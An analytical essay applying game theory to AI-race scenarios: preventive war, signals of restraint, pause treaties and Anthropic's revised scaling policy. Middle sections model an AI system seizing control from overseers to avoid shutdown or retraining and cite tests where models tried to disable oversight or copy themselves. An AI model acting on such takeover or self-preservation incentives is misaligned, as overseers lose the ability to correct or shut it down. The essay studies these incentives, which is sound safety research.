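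To see how large a shift is needed, let *p* be B's chance of winning now, *p*′ its chance later, *c* the cost of war per period and *F* the weight of the future. B attacks if (*p* − *c*)(1 + *F*) is larger than 1 + *F*(*p*′ − *c*), which simplifies to

*F*(*p* − *p*′) > 1 − *p* + *c*.

(This holds as long as *p*′ is at least *c*.) The left side is what B loses by waiting, and the right side is the most that A can add to B's share today to make up for it. In the example, 1.6 is greater than 0.6. If B still had a 40 per cent chance of winning after the breakthrough, the left side would be 0.4, and A could keep the peace with a concession today. A scenario in which AI changes the balance of power slowly is therefore much less exposed to this problem than one in which the change takes a few months.

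B may also doubt that the breakthrough will happen. If it doesn't, B can still get at least 0.4 per period later. If the probability of a breakthrough is *q*, peace can therefore be worth 1 + 4 × 0.4 × (1 − *q*), which falls below 2.0 when *q* is above 37.5 per cent.

B also doesn't have to assume the worst about A. Suppose that A gives B 0.45 today and B thinks A will keep doing so later with probability *k*. Waiting is worth 0.45 + 1.8*k*, which is at least 2.0 only if *k* is 86 per cent or more. The writer of the kind ending needs to explain why B is that confident. B has to decide before it finds out whether A is kind, so A's later kindness can't explain why B waited.

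### Can the leader show that it will be kind?

In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) look for ways to give B this confidence. They write about the United States and define "trampling" as using a decisive strategic advantage to threaten another country's survival. Restraint means deciding not to trample adversaries even after gaining the ability to do it easily. They claim only that restraint deserves to be compared with other ways to avoid a preventive war, not that it is the best one. They note that analysts disagree widely about how likely such a war is, with Hendrycks and colleagues near the high end.

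Their game, in which A is the state heading for the advantage, has this order of moves:

1. Chance decides whether A is restrained or aggressive. A knows which it is, and B knows only the probabilities.
2. A chooses how large a signal of restraint to send.
3. B sees the signal and either attacks or waits. An attack ends the game.
4. If B has waited, A gains its decisive advantage and either abuses it or does not.

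If B doesn't attack and A doesn't abuse its advantage, both states get 0, apart from any loss from signalling. If B attacks, each state loses *c*. If A abuses its advantage, B loses more than *c*, while A gains a positive amount *V* if it is aggressive and nothing if it is restrained. Suppose each state loses 10 from an attack, B loses 50 from abuse, and *V* is 40. Without a signal, B attacks if it thinks abuse is more than 20 per cent likely, because at 20 per cent its expected loss from abuse is 0.2 × 50 = 10, the same as its loss from attacking.

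Patell and Guest then compare four kinds of signal, which differ in when A pays and whether its later conduct changes the bill.

| Signal | When A pays | Example | Can it stop an attack? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only if it abuses its advantage | A public promise that would be embarrassing to break | Yes, if the cost is at least 40 |
| Sunk cost | Now, whatever it does later | Money spent on making AI systems respect other states' sovereignty | No |
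| Installment cost | Later, whatever it does | The upkeep of such a programme | No |
| Reducible cost | Now, but it recovers the cost if it behaves | Assets that a third party holds as a deposit | Yes, if the cost is at least 40 |

**Tying hands** changes A's incentives. If an aggressive A gains 40 from abuse but loses 40 or more by breaking its promise, abuse brings it no net gain. B still doesn't know whether A is aggressive or restrained, but it no longer needs to. If the loss were only 30, an aggressive A would make the same promise as a restrained one, wait for its advantage and then break the promise for a net gain of 10.

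**Sunk costs** can work only by revealing whether A is restrained or aggressive, and here they can't. A restrained A would give up at most 10 to avoid an attack, since it would lose 10 if attacked. An aggressive A would give up as much as 50, because it would also get to dominate B later. Any sunk cost too large for an aggressive A to accept would therefore be too large for a restrained one. This reverses the usual result for threats, where a state that means to fight will give up more to prove it. **Installment costs** fail for the same reason.

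**Reducible costs** give A the same incentive as tied hands, without relying on anyone's disapproval. In Patell and Guest's most concrete example, the United States would keep many of its AI chips in a foreign jurisdiction and use them remotely. The host could seize or destroy the chips if the United States attacked anyone. A deposit that A gets back on a fixed date is weaker, because A can wait until then before breaking its promise.

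A signal separates the two kinds of state in one case. An aggressive A might fear that B will catch up if A leaves its advantage unused. If A fears this at least as much as an early war, and the penalty for breaking its promise is at least 50 (*V* plus the cost of war), it would rather refuse the promise and fight at once. B can then safely trust any state that makes the promise. This case requires an A aggressive enough to prefer war to keeping its promise, which seems a strange assumption for a writer to rely on.

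It is hard to make the penalty for breaking a promise large enough, which Patell and Guest call the power shift problem. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if doing so worked. Foreign governments normally punish a state by treating it worse, which matters little to a state that no longer needs them. A deposit that seems enormous today may be trivial to a country whose economy has grown many times over, so Patell and Guest speculatively suggest depositing things that AI can't make more plentiful, such as prized historical artefacts. A might also use its new weapons to take the deposit back.

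Patell and Guest add a type shift problem: A's leaders or their aims may change. If a restrained A has a probability *x* of becoming aggressive before it gains its advantage, B waits only if 50*x* is at most 10, so *x* can't exceed 20 per cent. They say that this can undo the result for tied hands, but their own condition already covers it. A penalty of 40 also deters an aggressive A, so a change of leaders matters only if the new ones value domination at more than 40. Scenario writers therefore have a reason to base the penalty on the worst leaders A might plausibly have.

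A could also try to make abuse impossible, which Patell and Guest call a foreclosure guarantee. It might build AI systems that refuse to help attack other countries, or weapons that can fire only in response to an attack. B would have to verify that the systems it knows about have these limits and that A has no other systems. The guarantee would also have to cover new technologies and later AI systems that the AI helps create. Patell and Guest don't think anyone knows how to do this reliably today.

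### How sure does B need to be?

In the hardest case, B is certain that A will gain a decisive advantage and wants to use it. Patell and Guest think a more realistic B would be unsure whether such an advantage is possible, whether the United States is about to get it, and whether it would abuse it. Suppose B gives each of these a 60 per cent chance, assuming the earlier ones are true. The chance of abuse is then about 22 per cent, just above the 20 per cent at which B attacks. If weaker measures, such as more congressional control over the use of force, lower the last estimate from 60 to 50 per cent, the chance of abuse falls to 18 per cent and B waits, even if none of the measures is convincing alone.

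But a signal can affect more than one of these estimates. Patell and Guest propose stricter oversight of secret programmes for AI-derived weapons, but warn that it could suggest such weapons are on the way. If the oversight also raised B's estimate of the chance that the United States is about to gain the advantage, from 60 to 80 per cent, the total would be 24 per cent, and the attempt to reassure B would provoke the attack.

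The game also assumes that an attack always stops A. If an attack works only half the time and *y* is the chance of abuse, B attacks when 50*y* is larger than 10 + 25*y*, or when *y* is above 40 per cent. Doubts about whether sabotage can stop an AI project therefore weaken deterrence but make preventive war less tempting. If A's power to sabotage deters B in one chapter, the writer can't explain B's patience in a later chapter by saying that sabotage never works without describing what changed.

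### Promises between people and an AI system

The balance of power may also shift between people and an AI system. Salib and Goldstein (2026), in *AI Rights for Human Safety*, analyse this as a game between "humans" and "AIs". They have in mind systems that are roughly as capable as people, can plan strategically and have goals that partly conflict with ours. Each side either attacks, meaning that it tries to disempower or destroy the other for good, or ignores the other and pursues its own goals. For humans, shutting an AI system down or retraining it to have different goals counts as an attack. The payoffs, with the humans' first, are:

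| | AI attacks | AI ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Humans attack | 1,000, 1,000 | 5,000, 0 |
| Humans ignore | 0, 5,000 | 3,000, 3,000 |

This is a prisoner's dilemma, so both sides attack and get 1,000, although both would have had 3,000 in peace.

The argument for these payoffs starts with the fact that an AI system is legally its developer's property. If a system shares 40 per cent of its developer's goals, the developer would rather replace it with one that shares 80 per cent. The system can't achieve its own goals once it is replaced, so it has reason to resist. The police and the government would side with the developer. The developer gets most of the benefit of a shutdown, while everyone else shares the risk that the system fights back.

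Some obvious remedies fail because of commitment problems. Humans could threaten to punish an AI system that misbehaves, but a system that already expects to be shut down has little more to lose. They could promise not to shut it down, but they can't show that they will keep that promise as AI improves. Salib and Goldstein also rule out a grand contract in which each side agrees not to destroy the other, because a side that had been destroyed couldn't sue for the breach.

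They propose giving AI systems the right to make contracts, own property and sue for damages, as companies can. Humans and AI systems could then make many small, court-enforceable deals, such as trading computing power for a cure for a cancer. Each deal would leave both sides slightly better off, and whichever side attacked would give up the gains from all later deals. Being able to punish cheating in later rounds can also support cooperation. The rights would also make penalties effective, because AI systems would have property to lose.

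The table shows that attacking is still dominant if trade raises the value of mutual peace to anything below 5,000. At 10,000, a side that expects peace prefers peace, but a side that expects an attack still prefers to attack, because attacking then yields 1,000 and staying peaceful yields 0. The game is now a stag hunt, and each side needs to be at least 17 per cent sure that the other will be peaceful before it prefers peace. At 6,000, it needs to be at least 50 per cent sure. So under the proposal, a story in which both sides stay peaceful can pass the check, but so can one in which both attack.

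The rights are also a promise, and a legislature could repeal them. Humans would want to keep them only while trade is worth more than what they could gain by seizing the AI systems' property. Likewise, an AI system that is becoming stronger would want to keep the peace only while peace is worth more to it than attacking. Suppose peace with trade is worth 10,000 to it, and its growing power raises the value of a successful attack from 5,000 to 12,000. It would then attack, and humans who expect this have a reason to attack first, as B did.

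Salib and Goldstein expect trade to remain valuable for a long time because of comparative advantage. Even a system that is better than people at everything may gain by leaving some tasks to them and spending its time on more valuable work. This is a good argument that the system does better by trading with people than by ignoring them. But trading must also be better for the system than taking people's land and energy, and comparative advantage alone doesn't establish that. Salib and Goldstein accept that a system strong enough to overpower humanity reliably might not need anything from us, and they limit their proposal to systems of moderate power.

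### When would an AI system confront its overseers?

*Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question* replaces the fixed payoffs with a formula. An AGI gets a reward of 1 in every period in which it runs. While it stays under human control, people shut it down with probability *p* per period. It values a reward one period away at *γ* times a reward now, where *γ* is between 0 and 1. It can also seize control, which costs it *C* once, takes up the current period and removes the risk of shutdown for good. The values of the two options are:

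- staying under control: 1 / (1 − *γ*(1 − *p*))
- seizing control: *γ* / (1 − *γ*) − *C*

The AGI's incentive to confront is the value of seizing control minus the value of staying. With *γ* = 0.99 and a 1 per cent risk of shutdown per period, staying is worth about 50 and seizing control is worth 99 − *C*, so the AGI confronts if *C* is less than about 49 periods of reward. With *γ* = 0.9 and a 10 per cent risk, the limit is only about 3.7. With *γ* = 0.5 and a 50 per cent risk, the AGI wouldn't confront even if *C* were zero, because it discounts future rewards too heavily.

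The paper then lets humans choose between trusting the AGI and shutting it down first. Its main theorem states that no stable peaceful equilibrium exists if the incentive to confront is zero or positive. If the incentive is negative, a peaceful equilibrium can exist. The positive case is the check for profitable deviations, because the AGI gains by seizing control if humans trust it. The theorem is too strong when the incentive is exactly zero. The AGI then gains nothing by confronting, and humans lose its services if they shut it down, so trust and cooperation is still a Nash equilibrium, though a fragile one.

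The result depends heavily on the assumption that seizing control always works. Suppose instead that an attempt reduces the AGI's payoff by 1 and that a failed attempt leaves it shut down with nothing. In the example with *γ* = 0.99, the AGI needs about a 52 per cent chance of success for confronting to be the better choice. For this reason, a scenario may fail the check if a weak system rebels early but pass if the system waits until it is stronger.

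By the same formula, if *C* is 1, a human promise must keep the shutdown risk below about 0.02 per cent per period, or roughly one in 5,000, to maintain peace. If *C* is 30, a risk of 0.45 per cent is low enough. Security measures that make a takeover costly therefore reduce how much the AGI has to trust its overseers. But the paper holds *p* fixed, whereas real overseers would change it as they learned more, and an AGI that expects them to become more suspicious has a reason to act sooner.

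### Does an AI system have payoffs?

All of this assumes that an AI system has preferences that an analyst can write down. Salib and Goldstein justify this by saying that such systems will seek goals, in the sense that their actions will tend to bring about some states of the world and not others, which doesn't require consciousness. They say companies are trying to build goal-seeking systems because these can do more valuable work. They also cite tests in which models tried to disable oversight or copy themselves elsewhere after learning that systems with different goals would replace them.

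A payoff has to describe what a system did in a test and also predict what it would do in situations that nobody has observed, including gambles between very good and very bad outcomes. Salib and Goldstein describe an experiment that shows why this is difficult. An AI system learned to collect apples and shields in a simple game where monsters attacked it. When researchers moved it to a version with no monsters, it kept collecting shields, although they were now useless. An analyst who had watched only the training would probably have concluded that the system wanted apples and used shields to stay safe. An AI takeover scenario differs from training far more than the game without monsters did.

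The confrontation paper relies on a theorem by Turner and colleagues to avoid the problem. Under the theorem, the best policy for most possible reward functions avoids shutdown in a broad class of simplified environments. If that carries over to real systems, an analyst can assume that an AI system prefers staying active to being shut down, even if the analyst doesn't know what else it wants. But developers don't pick goals at random, and a trained system need not follow the best policy for any goal. The theorem also doesn't cover how patient the system is or how bad it would consider a conflict, and those two values determine the outcome in the formula.

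It seems reasonable to give an AI system payoffs when the story specifies the system's goals, as *AI 2027* does for Agent-4. The check then tests whether the system's behaviour fits those goals. If the story doesn't specify them, the analyst should try several sets of payoffs. The analyst should also consider the case where the system has no stable goals and its behaviour is better treated as a chance event. The story also has to make clear who the player is. Salib and Goldstein argue that millions of copies with identical goals could count as one actor if they can coordinate, but a successor with different goals would be a new player.

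### A pledge that became costly to keep

Promises about AI have already run into this problem. When Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, first published its Responsible Scaling Policy in 2023, it pledged to pause development if its safeguards were not adequate for the dangers of its models. A new version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that pledge. Semafor reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

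Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told *TIME* that it would not help anyone if the company stopped training models while competitors went ahead. The company argued that a careful developer that stops lets the least careful ones set the pace, and can no longer do safety research on the most advanced models. Chris Painter of METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, told *TIME* that he understood the change but saw it as further evidence that society is not prepared for the risks. He also worried that without fixed thresholds, danger could build up gradually with no single moment that sets off an alarm. Transformer, an AI policy publication, titled its article *The end of voluntary pauses* (2026).

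In Patell and Guest's terms, the old pledge tied the company's hands, because breaking it would hurt the company's reputation. That was probably enough while a pause seemed unlikely or seemed like a minor setback. As competition grew, pausing would have set the company back further, but the penalty for dropping the pledge stayed the same. The company could also rewrite the policy itself, so it never had to break the pledge openly during a crisis.

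The new condition makes the remaining promise easier to believe, since a company with a large lead gives up little by pausing. But the promise no longer covers the situation that worries people most, a close race between developers with inadequate safeguards. Kaplan's reasoning is sound if rivals would continue whether or not Anthropic paused. If they would pause as long as others did, as in a stag hunt, dropping the pledge makes a joint pause harder to reach, because each rival now has less reason to expect Anthropic to stop.

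One company's decision is weak evidence of what states would do, especially under a treaty that neither side can amend alone. But if a scenario relies on a company's safety pledge, the writer should check it at the point where the company would give up the most by keeping it, and should say who can change the pledge.

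## Testing agreements that must last for years

The treaty in the pause story has to last for years, and either state could break it in any of them. Repetition also gives each state more chances to punish the other for cheating. A state that cheats this year may lose the benefits of cooperation in every later year, and that prospect can be enough to deter it even in a prisoner's dilemma.

### How the future can hold a treaty together

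Suppose the two states play the same prisoner's dilemma every year, with no fixed end. Each state gets 2 a year if both pause and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. Each state follows a *grim trigger* strategy, pausing until either one races and then racing forever.

Let *δ* be a state's patience, the value it places on a payoff next year as a fraction of the same payoff now. Pausing forever is worth 2 + 2*δ* + 2*δ*² + … = 2/(1 − *δ*). Cheating brings 3 now and 1 in every later year, which is worth 3 + *δ*/(1 − *δ*). Pausing is at least as good when *δ* is 1/2 or more. The threat is credible because racing is the best response to a rival that will race from now on.

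This assumes that A notices the cheating within a year. If A takes *n* years to notice, B gets 3 a year for *n* years, and the condition becomes *δⁿ* ≥ 1/2. A two-year delay requires a patience of about 0.71, and a five-year delay about 0.87. Patience is also lower if the relationship might end for other reasons, because a state gives less weight to payoffs it may never receive.

According to the *folk theorem*, players who are patient enough can sustain any outcome that gives each of them more on average than they could guarantee themselves. In this game, a state can guarantee itself 1 by always racing. A joint pause gives each state 2, and taking turns to race alone gives each an average of about 1.5, so patient enough states could sustain either. A writer who explains a lasting pause by saying that the states will meet again has shown only that the pause is one of many possible equilibria.

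In a prisoner's dilemma, cooperation fails if both states know which year will be the last. Both race in that year because they have no future cooperation left to lose. Since each expects this, both also race the year before, and so on back to the first year. In a stag hunt, the agreement can hold to the end because a joint pause is an equilibrium even in the last year.

If a breakthrough lets B complete a superintelligence before A notices, and this gives B a decisive strategic advantage, A will have no later chance to punish B.

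### A race that could end in any round

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025) build this possibility into a repeated game in their RAND report, *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*. They begin with a single round in which each of two states develops AI either at a cautious pace or at an accelerated one that takes resources away from reducing risk. Exactly one state builds AGI and gets payoff *A*, while the other gets payoff *B* (in the pause story, A and B were the two states).

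If both choose the same pace, each is equally likely to be first. If only one accelerates, the cautious state still wins with probability *x*, which is below a half. If anyone accelerates, both states bear a cost *c*, which stands for the risk of catastrophe. With *A* = 10, *B* = 2 and *x* = 0.3, one state's average payoffs are:

| What the two states do | Formula | *c* = 1 | *c* = 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
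| Both are cautious | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* | 6 | 6 |
| This state accelerates alone | (1 − *x*)*A* + *xB* − *c* | 6.6 | 5.6 |
| Both accelerate | 0.5*A* + 0.5*B* − *c* | 5 | 4 |
| This state is cautious alone | *xA* + (1 − *x*)*B* − *c* | 3.4 | 2.4 |

Accelerating against a cautious rival raises a state's chance of winning from 50 to 70 per cent. Winning is worth 8 more than losing, so the gain is 0.2 × 8 = 1.6, or in general (0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*). If either state accelerates, both bear *c*, so the game is a prisoner's dilemma if the gain exceeds *c* and a stag hunt if *c* is larger. If the rival accelerates, a state bears *c* either way and does better by 1.6 if it accelerates too, so joint acceleration is always an equilibrium.

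Abraham and colleagues summarize the result as a comparison between the risks and the first-mover advantage. But the risk doesn't have to outweigh the whole advantage, because accelerating improves a state's odds without guaranteeing that it wins. In the example, the advantage is 8 and the switch comes at a *c* of 1.6.

In the repeated version, AGI fails to arrive in each round with probability *p*, and the states then choose again. If each state must commit to one pace for the whole race and AI brings no returns along the way, repetition changes nothing, and with *c* = 1 the game is still a prisoner's dilemma. The result changes if the states use a grim trigger. A state that accelerates first then has better odds only if AGI arrives in that same round, because its rival accelerates in every later round. Its average gain is 1.6 × (1 − *p*). But it loses 1 no matter which round AGI arrives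 in, since at least one state is always accelerating from then on. Accelerating first is therefore unprofitable if 1.6 × (1 − *p*) is less than 1, which requires *p* to be above 0.375.

A round in this model lasts as long as the rival takes to notice and respond. If AGI has a 10 per cent chance of arriving in any given month, the chance that it hasn't arrived after nine months is about 39 per cent, so the rival has roughly nine months to react. If the monthly chance is 30 per cent, the rival has less than three months. The same inspections might therefore be adequate early in a scenario and too slow once AGI is close. The real limit is probably tighter, because in the model accelerating changes who is likely to win but doesn't bring AGI any sooner.

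The agreement is even harder to sustain if both states know that AGI will arrive by a certain round at the latest. With *c* = 1, both will accelerate in that round, so a state that accelerates one round earlier doesn't provoke a race it could have avoided. The same reasoning then applies to each earlier round, and the agreement fails from the start. With *c* = 2, the agreement can survive.

### Returns along the way

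AI also earns money and influence before AGI arrives. Abraham and colleagues let each state receive *C* per round if both are cautious, *D* if both accelerate, and *F* if it accelerates alone. Under a grim trigger, cooperation holds if

*c* + (*C* − *D*) × *p*/(1 − *p*) > (1 − *p*)(0.5 − *x*)(*A* − *B*) + *p*(*F* − *D*).

The left side is how much better permanent caution is than permanent joint acceleration. The right side is what a state gains from being the only one to accelerate for one round.

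At *p* = 0.3 and *c* = 1, an agreement without interim returns fails because 1 is less than 1.12. If joint caution brings 2 a round, joint acceleration brings 1 and accelerating alone brings 1.5, the two sides of the inequality become 1.43 and 1.27, so the agreement holds. Abraham and colleagues conclude that a long expected wait makes cooperation easier as long as *C* is larger than *D*.

That condition may well fail. Faster development could bring better products sooner, in which case joint acceleration yields higher returns than joint caution until AGI arrives. Suppose the returns are 1 for joint caution, 1.5 for joint acceleration and 2 for accelerating alone. At *p* = 0.9 the left side falls to −3.5 and the agreement collapses, though it would have held easily without interim returns. A long wait helps the agreement only if the states prefer the cautious years to the racing years. A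 scenario writer should describe the economy during the agreement as well as how the agreement ends.

Someone always builds the technology in this model, as in the moratorium game by Roussel and colleagues, so the model cannot represent a story in which nobody does. Even a *p* close to 1 only postpones the result. Abraham and colleagues list a future without AGI as a possible extension. They also note that punishment works only if states can detect when rivals are not cooperating.

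### When the rival is already racing

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* argues that the usual reasoning about delaying an irreversible investment fails in a race to AGI. Someone who can postpone such an investment has an *option to wait*, which is normally worth more when mistakes are costly and there is still a lot to learn. By that reasoning, a danger as large as loss of control should make states patient.

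In the model, a state that deploys AGI first spends *I* to do so. With probability *π* the system is safe and yields a prize *V*, of which the rival gets a share *S*. Otherwise both states lose *D*. More time spent on safety research raises *π*. The payoffs are:

- deploying first: (1 − *S*)*πV* − (1 − *π*)*D* − *I*
- letting the rival deploy first: *SπV* − (1 − *π*)*D*

A state is indifferent between the two when *V* = *I*/((1 − 2*S*)*π*). The loss *D* cancels out because the state suffers it in either case.

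Suppose *V* = 10, *I* = 1, *D* = 90 and *S* = 0, and *π* is 80 per cent. Deploying first is worth 8 − 18 − 1 = −11, and letting the rival go first is worth −18, so the state deploys even though it expects to lose 11. Without a rival, it would wait until the prize was worth at least 23.75. With a rival, it deploys as soon as the prize exceeds 1.25. The paper calls the range between these values the "suicide region". Doubling *D* would raise the upper end to 46.25 and leave the lower end unchanged, so a greater danger enlarges the region.

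The paper contrasts this with nuclear deterrence. A nuclear power that holds back normally survives, so its payoff from waiting is about 0, and a worse war makes a first strike less attractive. In the AGI race, a state that holds back still suffers the catastrophe if its rival's system fails.

The mathematics is correct, but the contrast arises because the nuclear state expects its rival to wait too, while the AGI state expects its rival to deploy. Suppose instead that the rival would deploy with probability *r* if the AGI state held back, and that both get 0 if neither deploys. Holding back is then worth −18*r*, and deploying is better only if *r* is above 61 per cent. If ruin is twice as bad, *r* has to be above 81 per cent. So the size of the catastrophe matters if the rival might hold back.

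This fits the other models. In the game by Abraham and colleagues, *c* also drops out when the rival accelerates but matters when the rival is cautious. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* explains the difference by noting that Abraham and colleagues model the choice before a race begins, while it models a race already under way. Its dismissal of voluntary pause agreements for leaving the payoffs unchanged is less convincing, because an agreement can also work by changing what each state expects the other to do.

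The model describes a real danger late in a scenario. According to the paper, inspections should calm a race while nobody is close to AGI, but near the end, a state that learns its rival is about to finish may deploy an unsafe system of its own. It has more reason to do so if it trusts its own safety work more than its rival's. If it thinks its system is 80 per cent likely to be safe and its rival's only 70 per cent, deploying first also lowers the risk of losing 90 by 10 percentage points. That reduction is worth 9, nearly as much as the prize itself. The paper proposes combining inspections with a treaty that shares the prize. With the numbers above, the follower would need about 49 per cent of the prize to keep competition from causing deployment earlier than is best for the two states together.

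The paper leaves it to future work to calculate the value of the option to wait. Its thresholds compare two payoffs at the moment of deployment, so a writer can use them to predict what a state would do if it expected its rival to go first, but not how long two states would hold back.

### Keeping pace with safety

At the World Economic Forum in January 2026, an interviewer asked Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, whether he would advocate a pause if every competitor paused too. He said he thought so. Dario Amodei of Anthropic agreed that this would be better, but said an enforceable agreement was very hard. Fudenberg and Koh open *Racing to Ruin* with this exchange. Their later paper, *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, examines when two firms would slow down without a government making them.

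In Fudenberg and Koh's later model, each firm can develop at any speed from 0 to 1, and safety research advances at a fixed speed *g* between those limits. If the more capable firm gets ahead of safety research, both firms risk a disaster that permanently ends their profits. A firm's profit grows at rate *α* with its own capability and shrinks at a smaller rate, *β*, with its rival's.

The state of the game consists of the two firms' capabilities and the level of safety. Fudenberg and Koh mainly look for *Markov perfect equilibria*, in which neither firm could gain by deviating in any state. Each firm's strategy depends only on the current state, so it doesn't punish past conduct as such. Under the pacing strategy, a firm that has fallen behind races to catch up, while the leader may slow down and let it. Once their capabilities are equal and safety has caught up, both firms advance exactly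 as fast as safety does.

The results are easiest to explain if the risk of disaster is a constant *λ* whenever the leader is ahead of safety. With *α* = 2, *β* = 1 and *g* = 0.5, the growth rate of each firm's profits is higher by (1 − *g*)(*α* − *β*) = 0.5 when both race than when both pace, so joint pacing is better for both when *λ* is above 0.5. But a firm whose rival races gives up (1 − *g*)*α* = 1 in growth by slowing down, so racing remains a best response until *λ* exceeds 1. When *λ* is between 0.5 and 1, joint pacing and joint racing are both equilibria. At *λ* = 0.9 and a discount rate of 3, pacing from the start is worth 0.40 times a firm's initial rate of profit and racing is worth 0.34, but if both firms are racing, neither gains by slowing down alone.

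Fudenberg and Koh then allow strategies that respond to the whole past, including grim triggers. If the danger is low and firms discount the future enough, every subgame-perfect equilibrium that starts with the firms level with each other and with safety is a permanent race. Threats cannot change this because each firm can secure the racing payoff by itself, and pacing offers less. In the middle range of danger, a threat to race forever can sustain pacing, and it is credible because racing is itself an equilibrium. At higher danger the same threat would not be credible, but firms can sustain pacing without it.

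In the last part of the paper, firms develop models in secret and learn about each other's only at deployment, after a delay *L*. A cheater develops at speed 1 while its rival keeps to *g*, so by the time the rival notices, the cheater has a lead of *L*(1 − *g*). If both race from then on, the cheater keeps that lead. In the middle range, pacing survives only if the delay is below a maximum. With the numbers above, this maximum is about seven times as long at *λ* = 0.9 as at *λ* = 0.6, because greater danger makes the race that follows less attractive to the cheater. Fudenberg and Koh suggest that placing outside evaluators in the companies could shorten the delay.

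Actors also need to see when a rival has stopped. In *Racing to Ruin*, where stopping is permanent, firms that observe each other perfectly stop by a definite point, because each knows that the other will see it stop and will follow. If firms learn of a rival's stop only after a long enough delay, racing forever becomes an equilibrium. A treaty's inspectors must therefore be able to confirm restraint as well as detect breaches.

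*Cooperating against Catastrophe* cites the scenario *AI 2040: Plan A* only in its review of related work, as an outline of how threats of sabotage might sustain cooperation between the United States and China. It doesn't test the scenario. The players in its main model are profit-seeking firms that cannot sabotage each other, and neither can win a decisive strategic advantage. Fudenberg and Koh reasonably suggest that their results might also apply to the two states.

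### How much time the treaty leaves

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* is a recommendation, not a forecast, in which the United States and China delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. Its Plan A illustrates what the writer of a lasting agreement has to specify, starting with how long a state would take to discover a breach and how far ahead the cheater would be by then.

*Introducing Plan A* describes how the two countries would move nearly all their AI chips to licensed data centres and could send auditors to each other's sites. The aim is for the United States to be confident about at least 98.5 per cent of China's chips. Rodriguez and Cox report that about 99 per cent of the relevant computing power sits in large data centres that states could declare, and that a covert project using smuggled chips couldn't keep pace with the open ones. These figures describe how much a cheater could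 hide, but not how quickly the other side would find it.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) sets a test for Plan A based on how quickly a cheating country could catch up as a pause goes on. In the main example, a follower six months behind a leader needs 12 months to catch up once the leader stops, because much of its progress comes from learning what the leader has already done, and it has less to learn as the gap closes. But both countries keep adding computing power during the pause, so a follower that cheats after one year needs only 8.6 months to catch up, and one that cheats after two years needs 5.7. A system that takes ten months to find a secret project would therefore be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

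Gan combines this with a prisoner's dilemma in which a state gets 2.5 if both comply, 3.2 if it breaks out successfully and 1 if it ends up in an open race. To make cheating unprofitable, the other side needs at least a 32 per cent chance of catching it in time, since being caught lowers the cheater's payoff by 2.2 and 3.2 − 0.32 × 2.2 is about 2.5. Keeping that chance constant takes more monitoring as the time to respond shrinks. After 18.9 months in the example, monitoring costs as much as each state gains from cooperation, so a voluntary agreement can't last any longer. If monitoring cost half as much, the limit would be 31.8 months.

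Plan A's pause lasts from 2035 to 2040, so both figures are far too short for it. But they don't settle whether Plan A would work. Gan describes the payoffs as illustrative, and the example stops development when AI can automate machine learning engineering, while Plan A pauses later, when AI matches top human experts. The example also treats being overtaken during the pause as a strategic defeat. In its 36-month pause, the leader would still reach top-expert AI first after restarting, even if it had ignored the cheating, so the breakout wouldn't be decisive if only finishing first matters. A treaty that also stopped the growth of computing power would keep the time to respond from shrinking in this way.

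The size of the lead can matter as much as the delay. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), which examines controls built into AI chips, assesses an agreement's stability partly by how much the first state to defect would raise its chance of winning the renewed race. In the game by Abraham and colleagues, that increase is 0.5 − *x*. If a treaty limited the increase to 5 percentage points instead of 20, the gain from cheating would fall from 1.6 to 0.4, and even a *c* of 1 would make the game a stag hunt.

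The AI Futures Project puts the chance that a covert project would succeed under Plan A at less than 10 per cent, and concludes that it wouldn't be worth trying. Whether it is worth trying also depends on how much the cheater would lose by failing. If success is worth 5, as it is to B in the pause story, and has a 10 per cent chance, cheating is unprofitable only if the loss from failure is more than about 0.56. Sabotage, which would lose B 8, is more than enough to make cheating unprofitable, but a mild rebuke might not be. A reader objected that China would gain from signing and cheating whatever happened, because the agreement would slow the United States. But China would get that benefit if it complied too, so the benefit is a reason to sign and doesn't show that cheating afterwards is a profitable deviation.

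Plan A's pause also has a planned end. If both states expect an unrestrained race in 2040 and the game is a prisoner's dilemma, the agreement can unravel backward from that date. The writer has to say what would keep the states cooperating after the restart.

### Punishment after a breach

A state has to want to carry out the punishment when the time comes. Gan's example meets this condition because a state that restarts development after catching a cheater gets 1, while one that keeps waiting gets 0.6. But punishing can be better than doing nothing and still be worse than forgiving. In the game by Abraham and colleagues with *c* = 1, two states that have switched to permanent acceleration would each gain 1 by returning to caution. If a state expects that return, the grim trigger does little to deter it from cheating. Gan avoids the problem by assuming that a state cannot stop a secret project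 once it has begun.

The pause story has the same weakness. Suppose A discovers B's project, and B offers to dismantle it and return to the treaty. Accepting gives both states 0, while sabotage gives A −6 and B −8, so A is tempted to accept, and its threat of sabotage is credible only if B would keep building. If B expects A to accept and has a 50 per cent chance of escaping detection, cheating is worth 0.5 × 5 + 0.5 × 0 = 2.5, which is more than the 0 from complying, so B cheats.

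The treaty could set a penalty in advance that B must accept to be forgiven for cheating. If B has to give up something worth more than 5 when A catches it, B no longer gains by cheating. B would accept any penalty below 8 to avoid sabotage, and A would rather receive compensation than attack. The penalty has to be one that A will insist on, and it shouldn't bring either state closer to a decisive strategic advantage. Letting A build alone for a year wouldn't meet the second condition, because A might use that year to win. Money held by a third country would be safer, as long as B can't recover it by threatening to leave the treaty.

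## Having language models write the game

So far, each game has been small enough to write out by hand. A long scenario can contain dozens of decisions, and a coder who has to build a tree for each one will probably check only the decisions that already look doubtful. A language model can draft the trees much faster. Usually the model only translates the text into a formal game, and ordinary software finds the equilibria. This is sensible because language models make mistakes in logic and arithmetic that solvers don't.

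### From text to game tree

*From Natural Language to Extensive-Form Game Representations* (Deng, Wang and Savani, 2025) describes GameInterpreter, a system that uses a language model to turn a natural-language description into a game tree. The system writes code for pygambit, the Python interface to Gambit, which stores game trees and computes their equilibria.

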